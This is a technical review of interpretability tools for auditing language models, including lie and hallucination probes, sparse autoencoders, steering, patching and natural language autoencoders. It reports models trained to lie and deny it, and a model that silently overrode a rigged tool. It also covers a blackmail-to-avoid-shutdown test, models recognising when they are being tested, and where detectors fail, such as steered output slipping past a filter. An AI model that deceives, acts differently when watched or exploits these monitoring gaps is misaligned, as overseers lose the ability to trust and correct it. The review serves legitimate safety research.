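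Broader training data may help too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on each of five types of truth worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together worked well on every dataset. Because its training included every kind of lie in the test, this result shows that a shared direction exists but not that the probe would detect a new kind of lie.

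All these lies came from prompts or staged scenarios, but the worry is that a model will learn to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. One treats every user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates "I was very pleased" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. For the test, the researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Many earlier model organisms lack such evidence, so they may have learned to give false answers without believing those answers were false.

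Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. For a probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type, the median fell from 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell to 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell, where guessing gives 0.5. If the probe still flags 1% of honest answers, a score of 0.52 means it catches about 5% of lies. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the problem is probably due in part to a threshold that no longer fits.

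Cooney and colleagues also tried a probe that reads the model's activations while it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When they gave an ordinary model the same secret about gender in a system prompt, this probe scored 0.85 and the older type scored 0.50. The older type therefore fails on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or from a prompt, while training seems to weaken the follow-up probe. On the models trained to lie, a language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but the selection of cases favoured this method.

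Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they could contribute to a wider audit. That seems fair, although their tests of prompted lying are somewhat encouraging, since across 31 models the detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. However, a probe may not stay accurate if a model is trained against it.

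### Hallucination probes

Invented facts are easier to label than lies, because anyone can check a name or a date without knowing what the model believes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They prompted models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not.

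The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers used the same kind of labels to grade the probes, so the scores below are also uncertain.

The probe applies the logistic formula to every token at a layer 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, with the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty for comparison.

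| Test | Best uncertainty measure (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | Probe's recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 86% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.79 | 0.86 | 69% |

The medical and mathematical tests differed in kind from the probe's training data. The mathematical problems contain no invented entities, so the probe seems to have learned a broader sign of error. These probes transferred much better than most of the deception probes, perhaps because their training data covered many subjects. The type of data still mattered, since probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind on long answers, however many examples they had.

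Simple baselines are worth running as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities detected wrong trivia answers slightly better than the linear probe did (0.94 against 0.92).

In a second experiment, Obeso and colleagues ran text written by one model through another and applied the second model's probe. These probes also used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weights. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score a probe got on text from its own model. This is convenient for monitoring, but it means the probe does not depend on private knowledge held by the model that wrote the text. When a probe flags a statement, that is evidence that the statement is wrong, but much weaker evidence that the model that wrote it "knew" it was making something up.

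The LoRA probes raised recall on long factual answers to 72% at the same false positive rate. The researchers consider that recall too low for high-stakes use. They also made models stop and decline to answer whenever a probe's score crossed the threshold, which reduced hallucinations meaningfully but lost about half of the correct answers. The method can also miss false relations between real entities, such as a ruling credited to the wrong judge.

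### Probes built on sparse autoencoder latents

A probe can take a sparse autoencoder's latents as input instead of raw activations. If the latents match the features a model uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should ignore many accidental patterns and transfer better. Two teams tested this idea in 2025, and both found that probes on raw activations did better.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. For each task, it fitted a logistic probe to the SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. It then measured whether adding these probes to five standard methods improved performance when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. Adding them slightly lowered average performance under normal conditions and gave no meaningful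 gain with few examples or unbalanced classes. Plain logistic regression did better on average than the SAE probes with mislabelled data and on inputs that differed from the training distribution.

The transfer can fail. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

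At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. They also included harmful text with a harmless task attached, such as counting its words. A plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. No single latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar set, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

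The team also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These lost at most 0.003 AUROC on familiar data but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. The team decided to give less priority to fundamental SAE research, while keeping SAEs as a tool for exploration.

Some results favour SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, and Gallifant and colleagues found one on safety datasets. Both combined latents across all the tokens of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, with this change, SAE probes beat plain probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could also use all the tokens. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from weak baselines.

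Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used probes to predict from an AI agent's activations whether it needed to call an external tool for its next step. The probe on raw activations still outperformed the one on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, but Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE version because a reviewer can look up which latents triggered an alarm. That trade is reasonable where people must audit each decision, provided that the latents' labels are accurate.

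### What a high score can hide

The labels in a probe's training data often correlate with something other than the concern the probe is meant to detect. Smith and colleagues took their harmless and harmful examples from different datasets, and noticed that one of the most useful sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. In a task from Kantamneni and colleagues, AI-written text usually ended with a full stop and human text with a space, so a latent for punctuation separated them with an AUROC of 0.82. SAEs helped to expose both problems, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found the punctuation problem with a plain probe too, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest.

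This check needs no SAE, and an assessor should do it for every probe. Matching the two classes in length, format and topic also helps, as does adding examples whose topic or tone is misleading, such as harmless questions about poisons and harmful requests in polite language.

Labels can also be wrong, so a poor score on a test may be partly due to errors in the test itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a test set in which a model counts as lying if, in a harmful context, it chooses an answer that contradicts its previously established belief. When Cooney and colleagues had another language model check a version of this test for Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

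A linear probe can miss a feature that the activations encode nonlinearly, and lying could be one. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no question, one unit is 1 when the model says yes and another is 1 when it believes yes. The model is lying when exactly one of them is 1, which is the XOR function again. If all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic probe gives every case a 50% probability of lying, even though the two units determine whether the model is lying. A probe with a hidden layer can classify every case correctly.

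But the probe may then compute something that the model never computes. In this case, the model represents what it says and what it believes, and the probe compares the two. The more powerful a probe is, the less we can learn about the model from its success. Even a linear probe can memorise its training set. With 600 examples and 4,096 activations per example, it can almost always fit any labels perfectly.

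The usual way to check whether a probe has learned the task itself, instead of reading what the model represents, is a control task, introduced by Hewitt and Liang (2019). The assessor keeps the activations and the type of probe but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that follow a fixed rule. For example, the assessor could toss a coin once for each of 500 key words and give every request containing that word the same label. Because these labels are random, the model is not expected to represent them. If the probe predicts them on new requests, it must have learned which label goes with each word.

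Suppose a large probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the control labels, while a linear probe scores 92% and 60%. The linear probe gives better evidence that the model represents the concern, because the gap between its two scores is larger. Shuffling the labels separately for every example would not show this difference, because both probes would then score about 50% on new data. But control tasks mainly measure memorisation. XOR takes little capacity to compute, so a small nonlinear probe could pass the control task and still be computing the XOR itself instead of reading it from the model. Reporting linear and nonlinear probes side by side at least makes this possibility visible.

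Finally, a probe may detect information that the model never uses. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that encodes deception, removed it and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. The models' behaviour probably doesn't depend on all of them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. Researchers therefore still need to test a probe's finding by intervening on the model.

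### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a deception probe has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 replies. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, if r is the recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of replies that are deceptive,

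share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate f would have to fall to about 0.09%. Checking a rate that low takes many harmless replies, since 1,000 of them would produce less than one false alarm on average. The replies also have to resemble real use. If the assessor sets the threshold using simple instructions but users often ask for fiction, the false positive rate could rise to, say, 3%, and only about 3% of alarms would then be real.

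Common failures are much easier to monitor. If 20% of the entities in a model's long answers were invented, about 62% of the alarms from a probe with 65% recall and a 10% false positive rate would be correct, even though it is the worse detector on both measures. This is one reason a probe can be good enough for a reliability problem but not for a rare safety problem.

A probe for rare deception can still be useful as a first filter. In the example, a person or a slower, more accurate system would have to examine 1,089 replies instead of 100,000. But the filter would also discard 10 of the 100 deceptive replies, so the second stage could not catch them.

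## Testing a finding by changing the representation

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network with a hidden unit that stores information but has no effect on the output. The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by the weights 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its output is x. A probe on the first hidden unit would predict x perfectly, but changing that unit never changes the output because its weight is 0.

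The same thing happens in language models. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-2-XL study in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on tasks that use it. An assessor therefore has to test a probe's finding with an intervention.

### Steering, ablation and patching

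Steering adds a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often take v to be the average activation when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. Ablation removes the component of h along v, giving h − (v·h)v if v has length 1.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In Makelov and colleagues' example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. To patch a single direction from input A into input B, the researcher replaces h_B with h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v, where h_A and h_B are the activations on the two inputs and v is a unit vector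 in that direction.

| Procedure | What a change in behaviour supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | More of this direction is sufficient to change the behaviour | Whether the model normally produces the behaviour this way |
| Ablation | The behaviour needs this direction | Whether the removal also damaged overlapping features |
| Patching | The difference between two inputs at this point is sufficient to switch the answer | Whether other parts of the model carry the same information |

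A feature can be sufficient to cause an output without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Suppose a model refuses a request if it detects either a harmful topic or threatening language. Steering towards either feature makes it refuse, so each is sufficient. But if a request has both, the model still refuses after one is ablated, so neither is necessary. If the model instead refused only when it detected both, ablating either would stop the refusal, but steering towards one would not cause a refusal if the request lacked the other. An assessor who runs only one kind of test can therefore dismiss a feature that the model relies on.

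### Why equal pushes are not a fair comparison

Lampinen and colleagues steered the small network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. For each feature, they subtracted the activations their regression predicted with the feature absent from those it predicted with the feature present. They then added or subtracted multiples of the resulting vector for every test input. The easy feature's vector could flip every easy answer without changing any hard ones. The hard feature's vector could flip every hard answer without changing the easy ones, except at extremely large multiples. So the network used both representations, and each affected mainly its own output.

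A much smaller push flipped the hard feature's answers, because the two values of a weakly represented feature are closer together. Suppose one feature has a value of +3.2 or −3.2 and another has a value of +1 or −1, and the network answers "yes" for each feature when its value is above 0. A push of 1.5 moves the first from −3.2 to −1.7, still a "no", and the second from −1 to 0.5, now a "yes". An assessor who gave both the same push would conclude that only the second matters, although each fully determines its own answer. An assessor who used principal component analysis would make the opposite mistake and favour the first.

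The remedy is to scale each push to the feature's natural gap, which is 6.4 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The push of 1.5 covered 23% of the first gap and 75% of the second. If both pushes cover 60% of the gap, they measure 3.84 and 1.2, and both answers flip. Equal pushes are still useful for finding which feature a disturbance of a given size would disrupt first. This matters if the weaker feature makes a model refuse harmful requests.

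### Activations outside their normal range

A change that is the right size for one feature can be far too large for another. Changing the second feature by the first one's gap would take it from −1 to 5.4, more than five times any value it naturally reaches. The model's response to such a value may reveal little about how it normally works.

Even a moderate push can cause this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four activations. Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and switches on if the result is positive. For natural inputs the result is 0, −1 or −2, so the unit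 stays off. Adding the difference to the class B pattern (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The result is now 0.5, so the unit switches on and the network outputs "A". The output changed through a unit that no natural input activates, so the experiment can wrongly seem to confirm how the network recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues also measured this displacement in practice and found that mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a trained form of patching all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is often harmless, for example when later layers use only the sign of a number, so doubling it changes nothing. A less obvious danger is that an intervention can have no visible effect on the tested prompts but change behaviour in other contexts. This matters when developers steer a model to suppress evaluation awareness before release, because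 they want to learn how the unsteered model would behave. No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in varied contexts.

They also suggest moving the pushed activations back to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. In their example, this stops the answer from flipping. But it also stops the flip for the other class-B input, even though that flip worked through a unit that natural class-A inputs do use. The check can therefore reject a sound result as well as a spurious one.

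*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, instead measures how far a patched activation a lies from the average μ of natural ones:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the natural activations. By default, the library flags any D above 2. For a single number that follows a bell curve, about 5% of natural values lie beyond this threshold. But for a component with 768 numbers, the typical natural distance is about √768, or 28, so the default would flag practically everything. A safer threshold is a high percentile, such as the 95th, of D for natural activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

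### Backup mechanisms

Ablation can also miss a component that the model uses. McGrath and colleagues (2023, cited in Makelov et al.) found that after a component of a large language model is ablated, later components that are normally inactive can perform its function.

Suppose component A adds 1 to a model's tendency to refuse, and component B adds 1 only if A's contribution is missing. Removing either one leaves the total at 1, but removing both brings it to 0. Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. An assessor can instead remove suspected groups together, or measure a component's direct contribution to the output, excluding any changes it causes in later components.

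Removing a direction may also change nothing because other directions encode the same information. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that encode deception, so a model may rely on that information and still be unaffected when one of them is removed. Lee and colleagues saw no effect when they removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1. The model may not have used that direction, or other directions may have served the same function. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a feature.

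### Patches that work through dormant directions

Patching can produce exactly the predicted behaviour by a route the model does not normally use. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch appears to work perfectly, but the third unit, which normally carries the number, still holds 1. The output changed because the disconnected first unit differed between the two inputs, and patching along the shared direction turned part of that difference into activity in the dormant second unit.

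Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone. The right completion is "Mary". The researchers used an algorithm to find two directions that, when patched, make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. One direction lay in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other lay in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. They then removed the part of each direction that lies in a disconnected subspace and patched again.

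| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name above the right one. Removing the disconnected part preserved most of the residual-stream direction's effect but eliminated most of the MLP direction's. Patching one direction in the MLP layer also had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, which is suspicious. Such layers have many disconnected dimensions in which the problem can arise. This one has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its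 dimensions are disconnected.

Wu and colleagues dispute the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also object that the test can reject a genuine direction. When they removed the disconnected part of the tiny network's third unit and patched from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect. This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. If its length is restored, the patch gives 5, but so does a patch along the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters. The tiny network is therefore a poor example for judging the test either way.

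Their objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. They consider a 4.2% flip rate a failure to find anything relevant, given that the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. The preference measure can also make a small change look large. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a drop of about 50%, though the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so it is significant if changing one of them consistently removes half of the preference.

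In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov, Lange and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained to return. The two sides later came closer to agreement, and Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset, and that patching the residual stream is safer.

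Both sides' arguments lead to the same precautions. An assessor should fit a direction on many examples, test it on others, and be wary if the direction has a much larger effect than the whole component that contains it.

### Controls for an intervention

Steering a model strongly in almost any direction will change its behaviour, so an assessor needs to know what a random direction does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. They compared directions at a fixed side effect, measured as the average change in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share it declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same side effect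 raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the increase depended on the direction chosen.

The same control undermined another apparent effect. Among wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five other attempts, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These percentages are based on only 33 to 71 questions per model. Without the control, an assessor might have concluded that the direction helps a model retrieve facts.

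How an effect grows with the strength of the push also matters. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) combined a mathematical analysis with tests on eleven language models. As the push grew, the probability of most words related to the concept rose and then fell. The share of answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, levelling off at high strengths. Pushing in either direction worsened general performance. For small pushes, the decline was roughly proportional to the square of the strength, so doubling the push made the decline about four times as large.

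They also prove that at extreme strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. The added vector is so much larger than the rest of the activations that it alone determines which words are likely. Steering strongly towards "evil" made words such as "horrifying" and "murderous" likely. If a behaviour appears only at that strength, the experiment shows which words the vector makes likely, but almost nothing about how the model handles the prompt.

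Testing a single steering strength can therefore mislead, and so can reporting a single slope. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises steering in 14 models by the slope of the response, but only where a straight line explains at least 90% of the variation. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies where on the response curve behaviour first flips, where steering works best and where the output collapses. An assessor should give most weight to effects that appear well before the collapse and within the feature's natural range.

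Side effects need their own tests, because an intervention may change the target behaviour by damaging something else. If a model stops giving dangerous instructions after an ablation, it should still be able to explain ordinary chemistry. Tests on neutral text will not reveal every problem. In the study of emotions, steering Qwen2.5 models made them produce Chinese words that matched the target emotion, and these words could get past a safety filter built for another language.

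### How reliably steering works

Even in a well-controlled test, an average can conceal opposite effects on different inputs. If a push raises a score by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is +1. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found that mean-difference steering moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. In the paper's own experiments, the mean-difference vector had the wrong sign in most layers on three of four tasks. Assessors should therefore report the share of inputs that moved as predicted and the results for several layers.

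Some of this unreliability is predictable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can quickly check both before steering. Braun argues that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. In that case, failed steering is a reason to doubt the direction before doubting that the model uses the feature.

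The direction that best detects a feature can be a poor one to push activations along. Suppose one unit holds a feature plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise. But the feature changes only the first unit, while a push of length 1 along the probe's direction changes the first by 0.71 and the second by −0.71.

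Sadeghi and Becker found such a gap for truthfulness. The best probe direction had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in all three models, but steering along it changed their preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference did when the side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, though Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of this to differences between the texts used for probing and for steering. If steering along a probe's direction does nothing, an assessor should therefore try the mean difference before concluding that the model does not use what the probe detects.

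## Translating activations into words in assessments before release

Probes and sparse autoencoders produce scores and labels that someone must then interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short passages of ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, which now uses it to examine models before release. Because the text is easy to read, assessors may trust more of it than the evidence supports.

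### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and describes that activation in under 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's plain-language account, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

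Let h be an activation scaled to length 1, z the verbalizer's description and AR(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E averages over activations from a large collection of text and over the descriptions. Researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which works like the R² of a regression: 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time.

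The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when asked to put activations into words, because it was never trained on inputs with a late-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They first trained both halves of the NLA on these lists, which brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

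The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Accuracy and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could predict what information an activation carried. Scores improved during training, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the input would probably do well on all five tests, so good scores don't show that an NLA finds anything a careful reader of the transcript would miss.

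NLAs also invent details, which the researchers call confabulation. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

When the team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The reconstructor offers a weaker check than repetition. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this can't show whether a particular claim is true.

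All of these checks test claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Assessors mostly want to know what the model believed or intended, and there is no text to check those claims against. Such claims need other evidence, which some of the team's case studies provide.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. The team therefore suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

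In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method that traces which features influence an output supported part of this account, showing that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

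An assessor can also edit a description and test whether the edit changes behaviour. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, it usually ended with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted the related words to match. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time and some of the endings were garbled, but the result suggests that the description captured something the model used.

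### Whether reconstruction favours strong features

Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an NLA is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so it probably also favours strongly represented features. In Lampinen and colleagues' basic network, the hard feature explained about 5% of the variance. An NLA for that network could leave the hard feature out of every description and still reach an FVE of 0.95, well above what the Claude NLAs achieve. This is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result.

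Reinforcement learning could add to the problem. Suppose a strong feature contributes 10 to an activation's squared length and a weak one contributes 1. A description that captures the strong feature slightly more precisely, and so reduces the error by 2, will score higher than a vaguer description that also mentions the weak feature. The verbalizer would then learn to refine its description of the strong feature first.

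A verbalizer may capture rare features better than an SAE does. An SAE has to reserve a latent for a feature that appears in one input in 10,000, whereas a verbalizer only has to mention the feature when it appears. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model, so it already has words for most of what the model has learned. However, its training data still contains few examples of each rare feature.

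The initial training lists could introduce a different bias, because they contained whatever mattered most for predicting the next words. Descriptions might therefore seldom include an aim that doesn't affect the next few words, even if the model would act on it later. The choice of layer also matters. In a model with a planted motive, an NLA trained on a layer just before the network's midpoint produced terms for that motive, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not.

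Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even though a probe could detect it. But an NLA may be able to read information that the activations encode nonlinearly, which a linear probe or an SAE would miss.

The number of tokens needed also limits coverage. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about five million tokens of description. The team considers longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, so assessors have to choose which parts to read.

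### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?". Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, for instance because an earlier instruction told the model what to talk about. An oracle is useful when an assessor has a specific question, but it can use that question to construct a plausible answer. An NLA isn't given a question, so a mention of testing in its description is stronger evidence that the model is aware of being evaluated than a "yes" from an oracle.

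Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could shift scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may be possible. Preparing the model by training it to reproduce the text before an activation was simpler than NLA training, needed less computation, and often worked about as well.

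### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning expressed no suspicion that it was being tested. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Because no one can check such a statement against the model's true belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in ways that should raise or lower that belief and looked at whether the NLA's results moved accordingly. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to testing in the NLA's description of any of them. The grading model's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186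 descriptions.

The first comparison was between 16 evaluations and real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. With only 50 transcripts from real use, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations just above 5% may not differ from real use.

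The team then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within noise.

The measure can miss much of a model's awareness that it is being tested. If the model represents the test at only 40 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance of including one of them. On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly stated. Even tokens right next to the statement had descriptions that did not mention a test, so a larger sample might not have fixed this. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

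A simpler option is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. However, the model might work out the answer from clues it had not put together earlier, and a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes might also work, and an assessor who only wants to track this one feature could reasonably start with them.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

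If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, making it less aware of the test should reveal how it would otherwise behave. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the independent evaluator METR said its main concern with Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 was evaluation awareness.

For that model, Anthropic built steering vectors from the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. It added these vectors at every layer, usually at a tenth of the typical size of a middle-layer activation, which mostly left the output coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from this work. In six, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested, even without steering. In the other three, stronger steering away from awareness steadily reduced both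 the awareness the model expressed and the awareness the NLA detected.

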